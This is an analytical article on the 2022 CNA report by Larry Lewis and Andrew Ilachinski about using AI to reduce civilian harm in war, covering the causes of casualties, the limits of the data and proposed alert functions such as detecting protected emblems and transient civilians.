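# "Leveraging AI to Mitigate Civilian Harm": the 2022 CNA report by Larry Lewis and Andrew Ilachinski

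## The report, its authors and the question it asks

*Leveraging AI to Mitigate Civilian Harm*, by Larry Lewis and Andrew Ilachinski, is a research paper on how armed forces could use artificial intelligence (AI) to reduce the harm they do to civilians by accident. The American research organisation CNA published it as an occasional paper, which it dates 3 February 2022 and lists at 82 pages. Lewis and Ilachinski sort past incidents by what went wrong, look for points at which a military could have prevented the harm, and match those points to existing AI techniques. They suggest four functions for governments to start with.

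Civilian harm means death, injury or damage that military operations cause to civilians. Lewis and Ilachinski deal mainly with direct, unintended harm, such as when a bomb kills a family that nobody knew was in the building, or a soldier shoots a driver he mistakes for an attacker. They discuss slower effects, such as a town losing its water after a strike on a power station, only briefly.

CNA is a nonprofit body that runs the Center for Naval Analyses, the US Department of the Navy's federally funded research centre. It did this work under a federal contract, and the documentation page of Lewis and Ilachinski's paper lists the Office of the Chief of Naval Operations as sponsor. According to a notice at the front, the opinions are CNA's and not necessarily the sponsor's. So the paper is not US policy, though its authors work very close to the people who make it. A short public summary, CNA's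 *Leveraging AI to Mitigate Civilian Harm* (2021), came first. Lewis approved it for release in October 2021.

Lewis is the pair's specialist in civilian casualties. He spent a decade leading studies for the US Department of Defense on what its forces could learn from recent operations, according to Just Security's profile *Larry Lewis*. He and Sarah Sewall of Harvard wrote the 2010 Joint Civilian Casualty Study, on Afghanistan. He later advised the State Department on civilian harm and served on the US delegation to the United Nations talks on autonomous weapons. CNA's profile *Larry Lewis, Ph.D* credits him with writing President Obama's 2016 executive order on civilian casualties, but the 2022 paper mentions only CNA's work in drafting two of the order's sections.

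Ilachinski models complex systems. CNA's profile *Andrew Ilachinski, Ph.D* credits him with two of the earliest agent-based models of land warfare, which simulate a battle through the interactions of many simple units that each follow their own rules. He built a neural-network tool for naval electronic warfare in the early 1990s and surveyed military AI in *AI, Robots, and Swarms* (2017). The 2022 report takes its account of civilian harm from Lewis's work and its catalogue of AI methods partly from Ilachinski's.

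### Two duties

International humanitarian law (IHL), the law of armed conflict, forbids armed forces to direct attacks at civilians and requires them to take all feasible precautions to spare civilians when they attack something else. Lewis and Ilachinski call the first duty a negative responsibility and the second an affirmative one, and they think the debate about military AI has dealt almost entirely with the first.

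Governments have discussed lethal autonomous weapons since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a UN treaty. Their main worry has been that military AI might be inherently indiscriminate, unable to tell a military target from a civilian. One way to address that worry is to work out how a particular system could endanger civilians and change its design to remove the danger. Lewis did this in a 2019 paper for the Navy.

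The second duty applies even when a military uses no AI. If a crew plans an air strike without AI, the first duty doesn't apply, because there is no machine that might mistake a bus for a troop carrier, but we can still ask whether software might have warned the crew that a bus was coming. A state that refuses to field AI avoids the risk of indiscriminate machines, but it does nothing for the civilians whom people with ordinary weapons already kill by mistake. This seems a good reason to ask how AI could protect civilians, though finding out whether any particular tool would help requires empirical evidence.

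In June 2021, after Lewis and Ilachinski had begun work, Australia, Canada, Japan, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States raised the same question in a joint paper to the UN talks on autonomous weapons. They recommended that the expert group spend part of 2022 looking for ways the emerging technologies under discussion could reduce risks to civilians. Lewis had served on one of the six delegations, so the states may not have come to the question independently of him.

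Most of the first half of the paper is about casualties and hardly mentions computers, because Lewis and Ilachinski think AI works on specific, well-defined problems, and "reduce civilian harm" is not one. Militaries also struggle to act on such a general goal. Between 2006 and 2008, the coalition in Afghanistan tried several measures to spare civilians, but the number of harmful incidents kept rising. Lewis and Ilachinski blame wrong assumptions about how the harm came about. The incidents had to be studied before anyone could choose a tool to prevent them.

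### From friendly fire to civilian casualties

CNA came to the subject of civilian harm through its work on friendly fire. In the 1991 Gulf War, American fire caused a significant fraction of American casualties, and the Pentagon set up a testing programme to find out how its forces could recognise one another better. CNA analysts reconstructed simulated friendly-fire incidents from live exercises and compared them over time. When the United States invaded Iraq in 2003, they applied the method to real incidents, reconstructing each one from investigation reports, digital records from combat systems and press accounts.

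One of those incidents also harmed civilians. The reconstruction showed that a pilot had received information about a real threat and attached it to the wrong place, where there were civilians and friendly troops. Lewis and Ilachinski call this error misassociation. Nobody had spotted the error before, and the discovery led CNA to think the same method might explain civilian casualties.

In Iraq the main problem was escalation of force, the military's term for cases in which soldiers at a checkpoint or in a convoy fire on a vehicle or person that seems to threaten them. The coalition headquarters began tracking these cases in 2004. They caused over 500 civilian casualties in the first half of 2005. The 2022 paper is unclear about whether this figure refers to casualties or incidents, but the source it cites gives it as casualties. That source is *Reducing and Mitigating Civilian Casualties*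 (2013), which Lewis wrote for Joint and Coalition Operational Analysis, a Pentagon lessons-learned office. US forces changed their procedures in mid-2005, and casualties from this cause fell significantly.

CNA analysed the Iraqi data only after that decline, so the improvement is not evidence that CNA's method works. The analysis did identify risk factors, including soldiers' tendency to open fire at distances far greater than self-defence required. Lewis wrote in 2013 that the checkpoint lessons from Iraq did not appear to have reached Afghanistan.

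CNA's evidence first becomes substantial in Afghanistan. The coalition there, the International Security Assistance Force, began tracking civilian casualties in late 2008, largely for public relations. *Calibrating violence* (Gregory, 2022), a history based on declassified documents and interviews with coalition officials, traces the decision to an air strike on the village of Azizabad that August. Officials first reported no civilian deaths, then five, and, after an investigation, 33; the UN mission found convincing evidence of about 90. General David McKiernan, the coalition commander, then set up a two-person team in Kabul to keep a single spreadsheet of incidents. Lewis told Gregory that the team was created to manage the coalition's reputation, since commanders could not contest allegations without knowing what had happened.

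In 2009 CNA led a US military study of civilian harm incidents during ongoing operations, combining operational records with press and civil-society reports where available. The coalition revised its directive on air strikes and its checkpoint guidance, among many other changes. Lewis and Ilachinski report that civilian harm fell by 20 percent within the first year and kept falling.

Their account of air strikes best shows how the analysis worked. In the 2009 directive, the commander told forces to limit strikes on residential compounds. CNA reviewed the incidents of 2009 and 2010 and found that crews had become more careful about compounds but were still attacking gatherings of people in the open. The guidance was then made explicit about such gatherings.

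Other strikes had begun as urgent self-defence and carried on after the danger had passed, without the approval that an offensive strike needs. Forces received new guidance to stop once they had dealt with the threat. In other cases, a second strike hit people who had come to help the wounded. Some news reports alleged that aircraft were aiming at the rescuers. According to Lewis and Ilachinski, crews struck again because they judged that the first attack had failed, and had not properly estimated who might now be near the target.

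### The harm rate

From 2009 CNA also watched for trends in civilian harm. Because the number of casualties rises and falls with the amount of fighting, CNA used a second measure, the harm rate, which is the number of strikes that harm civilians divided by the total number of strikes.

Suppose a force carries out 200 strikes in March, 10 of which harm civilians, and 100 strikes in April, 8 of which harm civilians. The number of harmful strikes fell, but the rate rose from 5 percent to 8 percent. A commander looking only at the number would see an improvement, even though each strike had become more likely to harm civilians.

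CNA reviewed such figures for the coalition every month. In January 2011 its analysts saw the rates worsening for several types of operation and told the headquarters what seemed to be causing the trend. The headquarters changed its procedures, and both the rates and the numbers fell again. The changes plausibly helped, but Lewis and Ilachinski give no figures for the improvement, and a bad month is sometimes followed by a better one even without any intervention. The 2016 executive order included the practice of monitoring trends and responding to them.

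Lewis and Ilachinski warn in a note that the rate depends on the terrain, the type of operation and whether the enemy deliberately endangers civilians, so a higher rate does not prove that a force has become careless. The rate also counts a strike that wounds one person the same as a strike that kills thirty.

A strike is counted in the numerator only if somebody learns that it harmed civilians. If a crew believes it has killed fighters and nobody checks, the strike is recorded as harming no civilians. The count also depends on how civilian casualties are defined. Gregory reproduces a coalition briefing slide from 2010 whose small print defines them as women and children killed or injured, so an analysis using that definition leaves out every civilian man.

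### How far an outsider can check

CNA later extended the work to operations in Mosul, Raqqa and Somalia and to the Saudi-led coalition's war in Yemen. The total number of incidents is not quite clear. Lewis and Ilachinski put it at about 2,000 in the body of the paper but at "several thousand" in the executive summary. A later CNA brief, *Emerging Technologies and Civilian Harm Mitigation*, gives "over 2000", so the lower figure is safer to quote. The collection is large, but it includes only cases that analysts noticed and were able to study, so it is not a random sample of modern war.

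Outsiders can check some of the Afghan results. In January 2011 the coalition released its casualty database to the journal *Science*. PBS NewsHour's *Afghan Civilian Casualties Database Appears in Unexpected Place* (2011) reported that the records covered 2,537 civilian deaths over two years and attributed 12 percent of them to coalition forces. It also reported a 26 percent drop in the deaths that those forces caused. That is reasonably close to the CNA paper's 20 percent, although the two figures may not cover the same months or the same kinds of harm.

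The UN and an Afghan monitoring group each counted twice as many civilian deaths in total as the coalition did. John Bohannon, the journalist who obtained the data, attributed the gap to different methods and had heard no suggestion that the military was hiding deaths. The Afghanistan Analysts Network's *Counting the Dead in Afghanistan* noted that the coalition counted only what it saw and was not present in every province. A constant undercount would have little effect on the trend, but nobody can be sure that it was constant.

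A second release, covering 2010 to 2013, came through the British defence ministry. Using these records, Shortland, Sari and Nader (2019) found in *Recounting the Dead* that casualties caused by the coalition fell overall, though the pattern differed between air power and ground operations. Their finding supports the general direction of CNA's account and is the closest there is to independent confirmation, but it relies on the coalition's own records, which CNA had periodically reviewed and corrected.

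The cause of the fall is harder to establish. By Lewis's account, reliable Afghan numbers began only in 2009, which leaves a poor baseline for judging changes made that year. Reporting was also improving. Lewis told Gregory that some commanders had investigated every incident while others did so only when they suspected neglect or a crime, until General Stanley McChrystal, who succeeded McKiernan in 2009, imposed a standard procedure. Better reporting should raise the recorded count, so a fall despite it is encouraging. But McChrystal also restricted air strikes and made civilian protection a central aim of the campaign, and training before deployment improved. Nobody has separated the effect of CNA's analysis from the effects of these other changes.

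CNA is also judging measures that it helped design. Its analysts studied the incidents, recommended changes, monitored the results for the coalition and then reported that the changes had worked. CNA lists several Pentagon offices among its clients for work on civilian harm. These ties don't make the findings wrong, and people without access to military records could hardly have produced them, but readers have to take a good deal on trust.

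That applies most of all to the causes. According to Time's *Civilian Casualties on the Rise in Afghanistan*, the data released in 2011 break casualties down by month, region, weapon and perpetrator. They do not show whether a crew mistook a civilian for a fighter or failed to see a civilian next to one. Only the reconstructions can show that. The only appendix to Lewis and Ilachinski's paper is a taxonomy of AI methods, and it does not list the incidents for another analyst to classify again. Their proposals for AI depend much more on how they classified the incidents by cause than on the 20 percent figure.

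## How civilians come to be harmed and where it can be prevented

Lewis and Ilachinski trace accidental harm to two main causes. The first is misidentification, in which a force attacks civilians because it mistakes them for a military target. The second is collateral damage, in which an attack on a real military target also harms civilians nearby. Preventing each requires different information. A crew that misidentifies civilians has seen them but needs to know who they are. In most cases of collateral damage, the crew doesn't know that civilians are near the target.

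### Misidentification

Forces sometimes mistake civilians for combatants because of how they look. In a part of Afghanistan where coalition forces came under attack every day, American forces mistook girls cutting grass with sickles for armed men (CNA, 2018).

Soldiers can also mistake a civilian's behaviour for a threat, especially at checkpoints. US troops waved green lasers at approaching cars to make them stop. Some drivers thought green meant "go" and drove on, and the soldiers shot them. Lewis, Verleysen and colleagues (2024), in *Preparing for Civilian Harm Mitigation and Response in Large-Scale Combat Operations*, explain that the lasers were green because that colour gave the most power, and that nobody had considered how drivers would interpret it. Other information, such as a phone signal or an informant's report, can also make a civilian seem to be a threat.

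Misassociation, which CNA first came across in its friendly-fire work, occurs when correct information is applied to the wrong target. A surveillance crew following a fighter's car may switch to someone else's without noticing. The error can also happen when one person describes a target to another. In Kunduz, Afghanistan, in October 2015, a ground controller gave an aircraft crew the coordinates of a T-shaped building. The coordinates led to an open field, so the crew looked around and found a T-shaped building 400 metres away. It was a hospital run by the medical charity Médecins Sans Frontières. The controller, thinking of a different building, cleared the attack, which killed 42 civilians. The charity had sent the hospital's location to US forces three days earlier, and the hospital was on the American no-strike list, but neither the crew nor the troops on the ground had access to that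 list.

Some incidents are hard to place on the tree. In Uruzgan province in February 2010, US troops intercepted a radio message telling people to gather, hide their weapons and wait for the aircraft to leave. The intercept gave no direction, but a drone crew saw three vehicles and decided that the message was about them. The crew described the convoy as "flanking" the troops, although it was driving away from them. An analyst watching the video had noticed at least one child, but the ground commander never heard about it. Helicopters attacked and killed 27 civilians. We could fairly call this misread behaviour, a misleading signal or a misassociation.

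Lewis and colleagues accept that most incidents have several causes. They compare the safeguards against a mistaken attack to slices of Swiss cheese, where an accident happens when the holes line up. So a count of incidents by cause depends partly on which failure the analyst chooses.

### Collateral damage

In most of the cases that Lewis and Ilachinski reviewed, the people who decided to attack had not expected to harm any civilians. These cases differ from attacks in which a commander foresees civilian deaths but judges them proportionate to the military gain, which international humanitarian law can permit. For example, a commander might order a strike on an enemy headquarters knowing that a cleaner is inside.

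Forces that harmed civilians often had not noticed that civilians were present. Before a planned strike, a military may forecast the harm to nearby civilians in a collateral damage estimate, but the estimate can miss people who are already there. In several confirmed incidents, families were hiding in buildings in areas of heavy fighting. Watching a building from outside for hours does not prove that it is empty, and in Afghanistan women and children were especially likely to stay indoors.

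Civilians can also arrive after the military has made its estimate, as when a repeat strike kills rescuers. In one incident, the force attacked a second time because the first attack had damaged a car but left the man inside unhurt. When troops call for a strike during a fight, there may be no time for a formal estimate.

Transient civilians are people or vehicles that move into the target area around the time of a strike. Lewis and Ilachinski call their presence one of the leading causes of civilian harm in recent US operations. Drone operators often zoom in on the target in the last moments, which makes it harder to see anyone approaching. In Afghanistan, some crews learned to widen the view before deciding to fire. Others used a tactic called Shift Cold, in which they chose an empty spot in advance and steered the bomb there if civilians appeared after its release. The tactic worked only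 with laser-guided bombs. According to Lewis and colleagues, GPS-guided bombs could have been given a second aim point, but the Pentagon never sought one.

The remaining collateral damage occurs when weapons have unexpected effects. A bomb may miss and hit a house, or hit its target and bring down the house next door. It may also set off stored ammunition, causing a secondary explosion that harms people the bomb alone would not have reached. Lewis and Ilachinski describe these effects only in general terms. *Mistakes in War* (2024), a legal study, also treats secondary explosions as a distinct kind of mistake in the US counterterrorism campaign, alongside misidentification, undetected civilians and civilians who enter the area after a weapon's release. This suggests that the main categories are not unique to CNA.

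In its 2023 brief on emerging technologies, CNA restated the tree as 12 pathways to harm and reported that every incident it had studied involved at least one of them. It also claimed that AI could at least partly mitigate all 12, but it gave only examples of possible tools and no test results. The branches of the 2024 version also total 12: three kinds of misperception, misassociation, anticipated harm, four kinds of unnoticed presence and three kinds of unexpected effect.

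### Why precision is not enough

The coalition based its failed early measures in Afghanistan on the wrong assumption that when its forces harmed civilians, they had attacked a real target and hit people nearby. CNA's analysts found that in about half the incidents, the forces had mistaken civilians for combatants, so the early measures had addressed at best part of the problem.

Lewis argued in War on the Rocks' *We Need an Independent Review of Drone Strikes* that earlier reviews had looked only at the latest incident. Viewed alone, a misidentification can look like one crew's mistake, so the pattern went unnoticed until an independent study examined several years of incidents together.

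Suppose there are 100 incidents of civilian harm, 50 of them misidentifications and 50 collateral damage. The military buys a more accurate bomb with a smaller blast, which prevents 20 of the collateral cases and leaves 80 incidents. The new bomb might do little to protect a family hidden inside the target building. Even a bomb that never harmed a bystander would not prevent the 50 misidentifications, because it would still hit the person the crew had wrongly chosen.

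The drone campaign in Pakistan gives some idea of the limits in practice. Using public data, CNA found that about 8 percent of strikes since 2011 still seemed to cause civilian casualties, although the number fell sharply in 2013.

The figure of one half is rough, and it has been applied to different measures. CNA used it in 2018 for US-caused casualties in Afghanistan, Lewis and Ilachinski used it for incidents there, and Lewis and colleagues later used it for civilian harm in operations generally. Shares of incidents and casualties can differ because a single incident can kill many people. In July 2008, for example, US forces mistook an Afghan wedding party for a hostile force and killed up to 47 people. Lewis and Ilachinski give no separate counts for the branches, but their argument does not depend on the share being exactly half. If only 30 of the 100 incidents were misidentifications,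 a better bomb would still prevent none of those 30.

Misidentification can also undermine the military mission, since a crew that attacks the wrong people has often missed the enemy. Lewis and colleagues report that as special operations forces in Afghanistan adopted more measures to protect civilians, their rate of civilian harm fell and their mission success rate rose. This is evidence against the idea that protecting civilians must make a force less effective, though it does not prove that the measures improved the missions, because other things also changed over those years.

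### Seven stages and two loops

Most attempts to prevent harm to civilians concentrate on the moment of attack. CNA's civilian protection life cycle is a model of seven stages at which a military can act to reduce this harm. The example of a checkpoint shows how the stages work.

- **Mission and mandate:** senior leaders give the force equipment and rules of engagement suited to a place full of civilians.
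- **Planning:** staff put the checkpoint on a straight stretch of road, so that drivers can see it in time.
- **Operational execution:** soldiers check whether a driver has noticed their warnings before they treat him as an attacker.
- **Assessment:** after a shooting, the force finds out who was in the car, using outside sources as well as its own.
- **Response:** it treats the wounded, apologises and makes amends where appropriate.
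- **Learning and adapting:** analysts compare many shootings and commanders change the procedure.
- **Institutional capacity:** the armed services change their training, doctrine and equipment.

Two learning loops connect these stages. Operational learning uses the findings to change an ongoing campaign. Institutional learning builds them into the armed services so that the next force doesn't have to rediscover them.

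The United States has a poor record of analysing civilian harm and adopting measures to prevent it. In the campaign against Islamic State in Iraq and Syria, the coalition tracked civilian casualties but did not analyse them to find ways to prevent more, and the rate of harm rose year after year. A working group under the Joint Chiefs of Staff worked on the problem from 2009 to 2012. According to Lewis and colleagues, its only institutional result was one paper, whose recommendations the Pentagon did not carry out. Air Force guards also had paintball guns that reliably made cars stop, but the other services did not issue them.

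In *U.S. Department of Defense Civilian Casualty Policies and Procedures*, an assessment required by Congress, McNerney, Tarini and colleagues (2022) found that the people involved in an incident often never saw the results of the investigation. Lewis co-wrote the assessment, so it is not wholly independent of the CNA report, but the team also interviewed more than 80 people, including officials, military personnel and staff of outside organisations.

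### Patience, and a ban that backfired

Tactical patience means taking extra time, when the situation allows, to check a target and its surroundings before attacking. Lewis and Ilachinski give two real examples. A soldier at a checkpoint fired a warning flare at a car that had ignored earlier signals, and the car kept coming. He noticed the air was hazy and judged he had time for a second flare. The driver saw it and stopped. In the other case, a helicopter crew saw two people digging in a road that troops often used and suspected they were planting a bomb. Nothing required an immediate attack, so the crew moved to a different angle and saw that the two people were children.

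These examples show that a second look can save lives, but because both are successes, we can't tell from them how often a soldier waited and the driver really was a bomber. Lewis and Ilachinski accept that troops sometimes can't wait, as when they face an immediate threat or an important target is about to escape.

A measure that sounds humane can also increase civilian harm. Forces in Afghanistan stopped firing warning shots after a few of them had harmed civilians. But warning shots were one of the few ways to get a driver's attention, and Lewis and Ilachinski report, without giving figures, that civilian harm rose overall after the shots stopped. The mistake is easy to understand, since a warning shot leads to an investigation when it hits someone but not when it makes a driver stop.

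Other measures change the operation itself. One unit in Afghanistan replaced raids with census work alongside local forces, which helped it find fighters living among the population. Another placed snipers in advance so that it would not need air strikes on buildings when it came under fire. Lewis and Ilachinski call such choices tactical alternatives. They use "shaping" to mean arranging forces and plans so that heavy force is less likely to be needed near civilians, for example by letting fighters leave a city and pursuing them later.

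Lewis and Ilachinski think AI might help with tactical patience because part of it reduces to a well-defined rule to pause the attack if certain risk factors are present or certain requirements are unmet. Shaping has no such rule, because a planner deciding whether to let fighters leave a city has to consider where they will go, what they will do there and whether fighting them can wait. They consider AI too narrow for such open-ended problems.

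That was a judgement about the AI of early 2022, and newer systems can handle tasks that are much less tightly defined. The distinction is still useful because it is easier to test whether software pauses when it should than whether it has planned a good campaign. But a pause only gives a crew more time. The helicopter crew used that time to find a better view, and a crew that kept looking at the same image might have fired anyway.

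### Would the tree hold in a large war?

CNA built the tree from about two decades of operations, mostly against insurgents and terrorist groups. Lewis and colleagues wrote their 2024 study because the Pentagon wanted to know how to protect civilians in a large war against an opponent of similar strength. The United States has not fought one since the Second World War, so they had no recent American cases to analyse.

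Lewis and Ilachinski used CNA's older friendly-fire cases as a partial substitute, because those came from intense combat, real or simulated. In one incident during the 2003 invasion of Iraq, a ground controller could see only three arms of a crossroads and told a pilot that the enemy was at a T-junction. The pilot found an actual T-junction with troops at it and attacked. The troops were American special forces and their Kurdish partners, and there were civilians among them. Lewis and colleagues found that friendly fire and civilian harm shared many causes, and that these causes were much the same in small wars and large ones.

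Friendly fire of this kind is a failure of identification, so it is decent evidence that misidentification would continue in a large war but much weaker evidence about collateral damage. Lewis and colleagues also expect that commanders in a large war would more often foresee civilian deaths and accept them as proportionate. Their data contain few such cases, so there is little reason to expect the roughly even split between misidentification and collateral damage in Afghanistan to hold.

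Several known risks would probably get worse. An enemy could jam communications, leaving small units to decide on their own with less information and rely more on intuition. Troops without a safe area behind them would have fewer chances to be patient and have to return fire quickly, even in crowded cities. McNerney and colleagues found that the commands planning for such wars were unprepared to deal with civilian harm.

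Learning from civilian harm would also become harder. With so many attacks, Lewis and colleagues think the military would have to estimate harm across whole operations and investigate only some incidents individually. A broad estimate might show that air strikes in a city had killed many civilians, but not whether the crews had mistaken them for fighters or had never seen them. Lewis and colleagues therefore recommend that, before such a war begins, the Pentagon use exercises, experiments and wargames to study how the risks would differ.

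## The AI functions the report proposes and how they could fail

After sorting the incidents by cause, Lewis and Ilachinski looked for AI techniques that might prevent them. They present the results in two large matrices. The first covers almost everything a military might do to protect civilians, and the second focuses on nine measures. They recommend that governments start with four of the nine.

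### A map of where AI might apply

The first matrix has a row for each of 26 protective actions, such as rehearsing a mission or assessing the damage after a strike. The actions come from six of the seven stages of the civilian protection life cycle, excluding institutional capacity. The columns list 33 kinds of AI application, three from each of 11 fields. Lewis and Ilachinski put a black square wherever they judged that an application could reasonably support an action. For example, they matched mission rehearsal with inference engines, which are programs that draw conclusions from stored facts and rules.

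Every action in the matrix has at least two squares, and the average is 7.3. Lewis and Ilachinski think this strongly suggests a large, mostly untapped reservoir of things that militaries could do immediately. The squares can't support so strong a claim, because the two made every judgement themselves and a square means only that a use seemed plausible to them. It doesn't show how often the technique works, what it costs or whether anyone has tried it. Elsewhere they warn readers not to look for deeper meaning in the matrix.

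The counts are also inconsistent. In the text, planning has 54 squares (50 in the table of totals), operational execution has 43 (35 in the table), cyberspace has 23 (21), and training has 26 (25). The table's response row adds up to 31, not the printed 32. A second official copy of CNA's paper has the same conflicts, so they are not a fault in one file.

The table is probably more accurate than the text, because its squares add up to 188, or 7.2 per action, which nearly matches the stated average. The text's higher counts for planning and operational execution would raise that figure to about 7.7. The difference matters little, since operational execution has slightly more squares per action than planning on either count.

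The number of squares is a poor guide to what a military should build. Computer vision, the field in which software interprets images, has only 10 squares, one of the lowest totals, but all four recommended functions depend on it.

### Nine measures

The second matrix is more useful because it starts from the causes of harm. It links four leading causes to nine protective measures, and each measure to the same 33 kinds of AI. A planner worried about transient civilians can look up the measures that address that risk, and then the kinds of AI that might support each measure.

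Five of the measures are broad aids to judgement: a fuller civilian pattern of life, wider collateral damage estimates, better target development, more careful choice of weapons, and tactical patience. Lewis and Ilachinski recommend the other four, which are specific warnings, as especially beneficial and suitable for AI. They published no scores that would let a reader check the ranking, but the choice seems sensible because each warning depends on a narrow question, such as whether this is the same car as before, and testers can check the answer.

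Lewis and Ilachinski don't think AI can eliminate the risk to civilians. They list eight kinds of uncertainty that would remain, including buildings missing from an old database and a warehouse that has become a religious centre. They call some commanders' goal of no civilian casualties laudable but impossible.

### Four warnings

The warning about transient civilians uses live video of the target and the ground around it. Software like that of Project Maven, the Pentagon programme for recognising objects in surveillance footage, scans the video for people and vehicles entering the area and alerts the crew if it finds any. The crew can then hold fire or, if a laser-guided bomb is already falling, steer it to an empty spot.

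The software can't detect anyone outside the camera's view, and operators often zoom in just before they fire, so it would need a second camera or a rule that keeps the view wide. It also can't tell civilians from fighters. A crew that learns a man is walking towards the target still has to decide who he is, and may mistake him for another fighter.

Another warning would be for collateral damage estimates that have gone out of date. Days or weeks may pass between the estimate and the strike, and militaries have no standard way to check whether anything has changed. Lewis and Ilachinski propose software that compares the images used for the estimate with newer ones and highlights differences, such as extra cars beside a building, so that staff could redo the estimate.

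Such software has to distinguish changes that matter from moving shadows and different camera angles. It will also give no warning if the original estimate missed a family indoors and the family is still there, because the two images will match.

Software can catch a swapped target by following a vehicle through the video and checking that it is still the same one. If a fighter's car goes behind a building and a family's car comes out, the software should warn the crew, who should stop treating the car as a target until they know whose it is. The check might fail if the two cars are the same model and colour. It might also miss a misassociation that happens in conversation, as in the attack on the Kunduz hospital, where access to the no-strike list would have been a simpler safeguard than AI.

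Lewis and Ilachinski think recognizing protected symbols is probably the most straightforward function. Software searches the image for a red cross, a red crescent or another protective emblem, and alerts the operator or the chain of command if it finds one. Someone then has to check whether the site is protected, because a hospital can lose its protection and an armed group can paint a false emblem on a weapons store. Lewis and Ilachinski acknowledge this problem and describe the function as a safety net for emblems that people have missed.

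They also note that an emblem may be too weathered to recognise, and that infrared cameras make colours hard to tell apart. They give the infrared problem as a reason human operators miss emblems, but software that receives the same images would have the same problem. An ordinary house with a family inside has no emblem, so software that looks for emblems would not identify it as a place to protect.

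Galliott and Scholz (2018), in *Artificial Intelligence in Weapons*, had already gone further by proposing weapons that would abort an attack on their own if they detected an unexpected protected symbol. They specified "unexpected" to address misuse of these symbols, so the weapon would continue its attack if planners already knew about a symbol and had judged it false.

They also considered tampering. One group of researchers altered stop signs so that software classified them all as speed-limit signs. A second group showed that a system that first locates the sign in a scene still recognised them all. Galliott and Scholz doubt that any disguise would work from every angle and in every light, but they want more research. *A next generation protective emblem* (2024) explores a different remedy, a new machine-readable emblem with a signal that machines could authenticate, making it harder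 to fake.

Lewis and Ilachinski say the Australian armed forces had already shown in field experiments that symbol recognition was useful. This is the only field evidence they offer for any of the four functions, and they cite no source for it. They don't say how many emblems the software found, how often it was wrong or what soldiers did with the warnings.

Later Australian work shows that the technology exists. In a June 2023 interview with the Canberra news site Riotact (2023), Christine Boshuijzen-van Burken of the University of New South Wales (UNSW) described software that could detect the red cross and red crescent. A UNSW poster (2023) describes role-played battlefield scenes with weapons and protected symbols, filmed by a camera on a disabled weapon. It also warns that the software can fail to recognise weapons painted in unusual colours. Neither source can be evidence for trials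 that CNA mentioned in 2021.

### What an alert is worth

Lewis and Ilachinski do not work out how often their alerts would be wrong. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a force plans 1,000 strikes, and in 20 of them the crew has not noticed a civilian near the target. Suppose also that a detector catches 90 percent of these cases and gives a false alert in 5 percent of the other 980 strikes.

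| | Unnoticed civilian | No unnoticed civilian | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 18 | 49 | 67 |
| No alert | 2 | 931 | 933 |
| Total | 20 | 980 | 1,000 |

Only 18 of the 67 alerts, or about 27 percent, are true. Most are false, even though the detector sounds very accurate, because unnoticed civilians are rare. If the false alert rate fell to 1 percent, there would be about 10 false alerts, and nearly two in three alerts would be true. But setting a detector to give fewer alerts usually makes it miss more civilians.

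A crew shouldn't ignore an alert just because it is probably false, since it raises the estimated chance of an unnoticed civilian from 2 percent to 27 percent. Before a planned strike, if waiting a minute does little harm, 67 pauses are worth the chance to prevent harm in 18 strikes. In an ambush, when the crew is trying to save soldiers under fire, the 49 needless pauses could lead to deaths.

A pause helps only if the crew learns something from it, so an alert should at least show the person's estimated location.

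The 90 percent figure may be too high. The 20 civilians are people the crew has missed, so many of them will be hard to see. A detector that finds 90 percent of people in ordinary footage might find far fewer of these, and a camera outside a house may find none of the people inside. The Lieber Institute's *Artificial Intelligence for Better Protection of Civilians During Urban Warfare* suggests that AI could help soldiers see through walls, which would address one of the largest gaps in the four functions. Lewis and Ilachinski cite research on detecting people behind walls with Wi-Fi signals, but they don't include it in their recommendations.

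### What people do with the alerts

Operators can misuse a detector in opposite ways. After many false alerts, they may start ignoring it. Or they may trust it so much that they stop searching for civilians themselves and treat the lack of an alert as proof that none are there. Psychologists call the second mistake an omission error, meaning that a person fails to act because the machine gave no warning.

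Together, the two mistakes can cancel the detector's benefit. Suppose the crews in the illustration act on only half the alerts. The detector then prevents 9 of the 20 harmful strikes and leaves 11. Suppose also that the crews search less carefully because they have a detector, and so fail to notice a civilian in 37 strikes instead of 20. About 20 strikes would then harm civilians, the same as with no detector.

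There is little direct evidence of how soldiers respond. In *The Influence of Vision AI on Ethical Decision-Making in Military Contexts*, Boshuijzen-van Burken, Baker and colleagues (2026) report their 2024 experiments with Australian military cadets. Each cadet played a gunner protecting colleagues and had to decide whether to shoot in 12 short clips in which a stranger appeared with a weapon or a harmless object, such as a phone. Some clips carried a simulated AI label, which could be right or wrong, and others had no label.

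The labels had no significant effect. The researchers suspected that the clips were too clear for anyone to need help, so they darkened and blurred them and repeated the experiment with new cadets. The share of correct decisions fell from 78 to 69 percent, but the labels still made no significant difference. Most cadets were confident in their decisions even when they were wrong.

A camera with an unusual shape caused most of the difficulty. For a stranger in military clothing, shown in a clear clip with a wrong label, the researchers' statistical model puts the chance of a correct decision at 94 percent if he held a rifle and 32 percent if he held the camera. By this estimate, most cadets would have shot the stranger with the camera. Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues also write that the cadets tended to hesitate before shooting, which is hard to reconcile with that. The model showed no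 significant benefit from a correct label.

This is some evidence against the fear that soldiers will always follow the software, and equally against the hope that a correct label will stop a bad shot. But only 54 cadets were in the first round and 27 in the second, so the experiments could have missed a modest effect. The labels also described an object the cadet was already looking at, whereas an alert about a transient civilian would direct attention to somebody the crew had not seen, and people might respond to that quite differently. The 12 clips also could not show what happens after months of false alerts.

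Defenders of military AI generally accept that people have to stay involved. RAND's *Bridging Tech and Humanity* (2023) says that foundation models, the large general-purpose systems behind products like ChatGPT, could fill gaps in human thinking that lead to civilian harm, but should supplement analysts rather than replace them.

Dorsey (2025) argues in *The erosion of human(e) judgement in targeting* that over-reliance on computational models can displace the judgement the law requires when a commander weighs civilian harm against military gain, and might make such harm seem normal. Her objection applies most directly to software that estimates collateral damage. It seems to apply less to an alarm that warns of a person near the target, because the commander still does the weighing. It would apply more if a military began to treat the absence of an alarm as permission to fire.

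### Knowing where civilians live

Building a civilian pattern of life has 19 squares in the first matrix, the most of any of the 26 actions. Militaries already watch places before planned attacks, but Lewis and Ilachinski point out that this surveillance tends to record where threats are and not where civilians and aid groups are. A suspect's visit to a militant's house counts against him, but a visit to a clinic may not count at all. AI could combine drone footage, maps built from local people's reports and text analysis to give a more balanced picture.

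Some of this information could come from civilians. Devitt, Scholz and colleagues, including Lewis, later proposed a trusted international communications network to support humanitarian work and better decisions in war.

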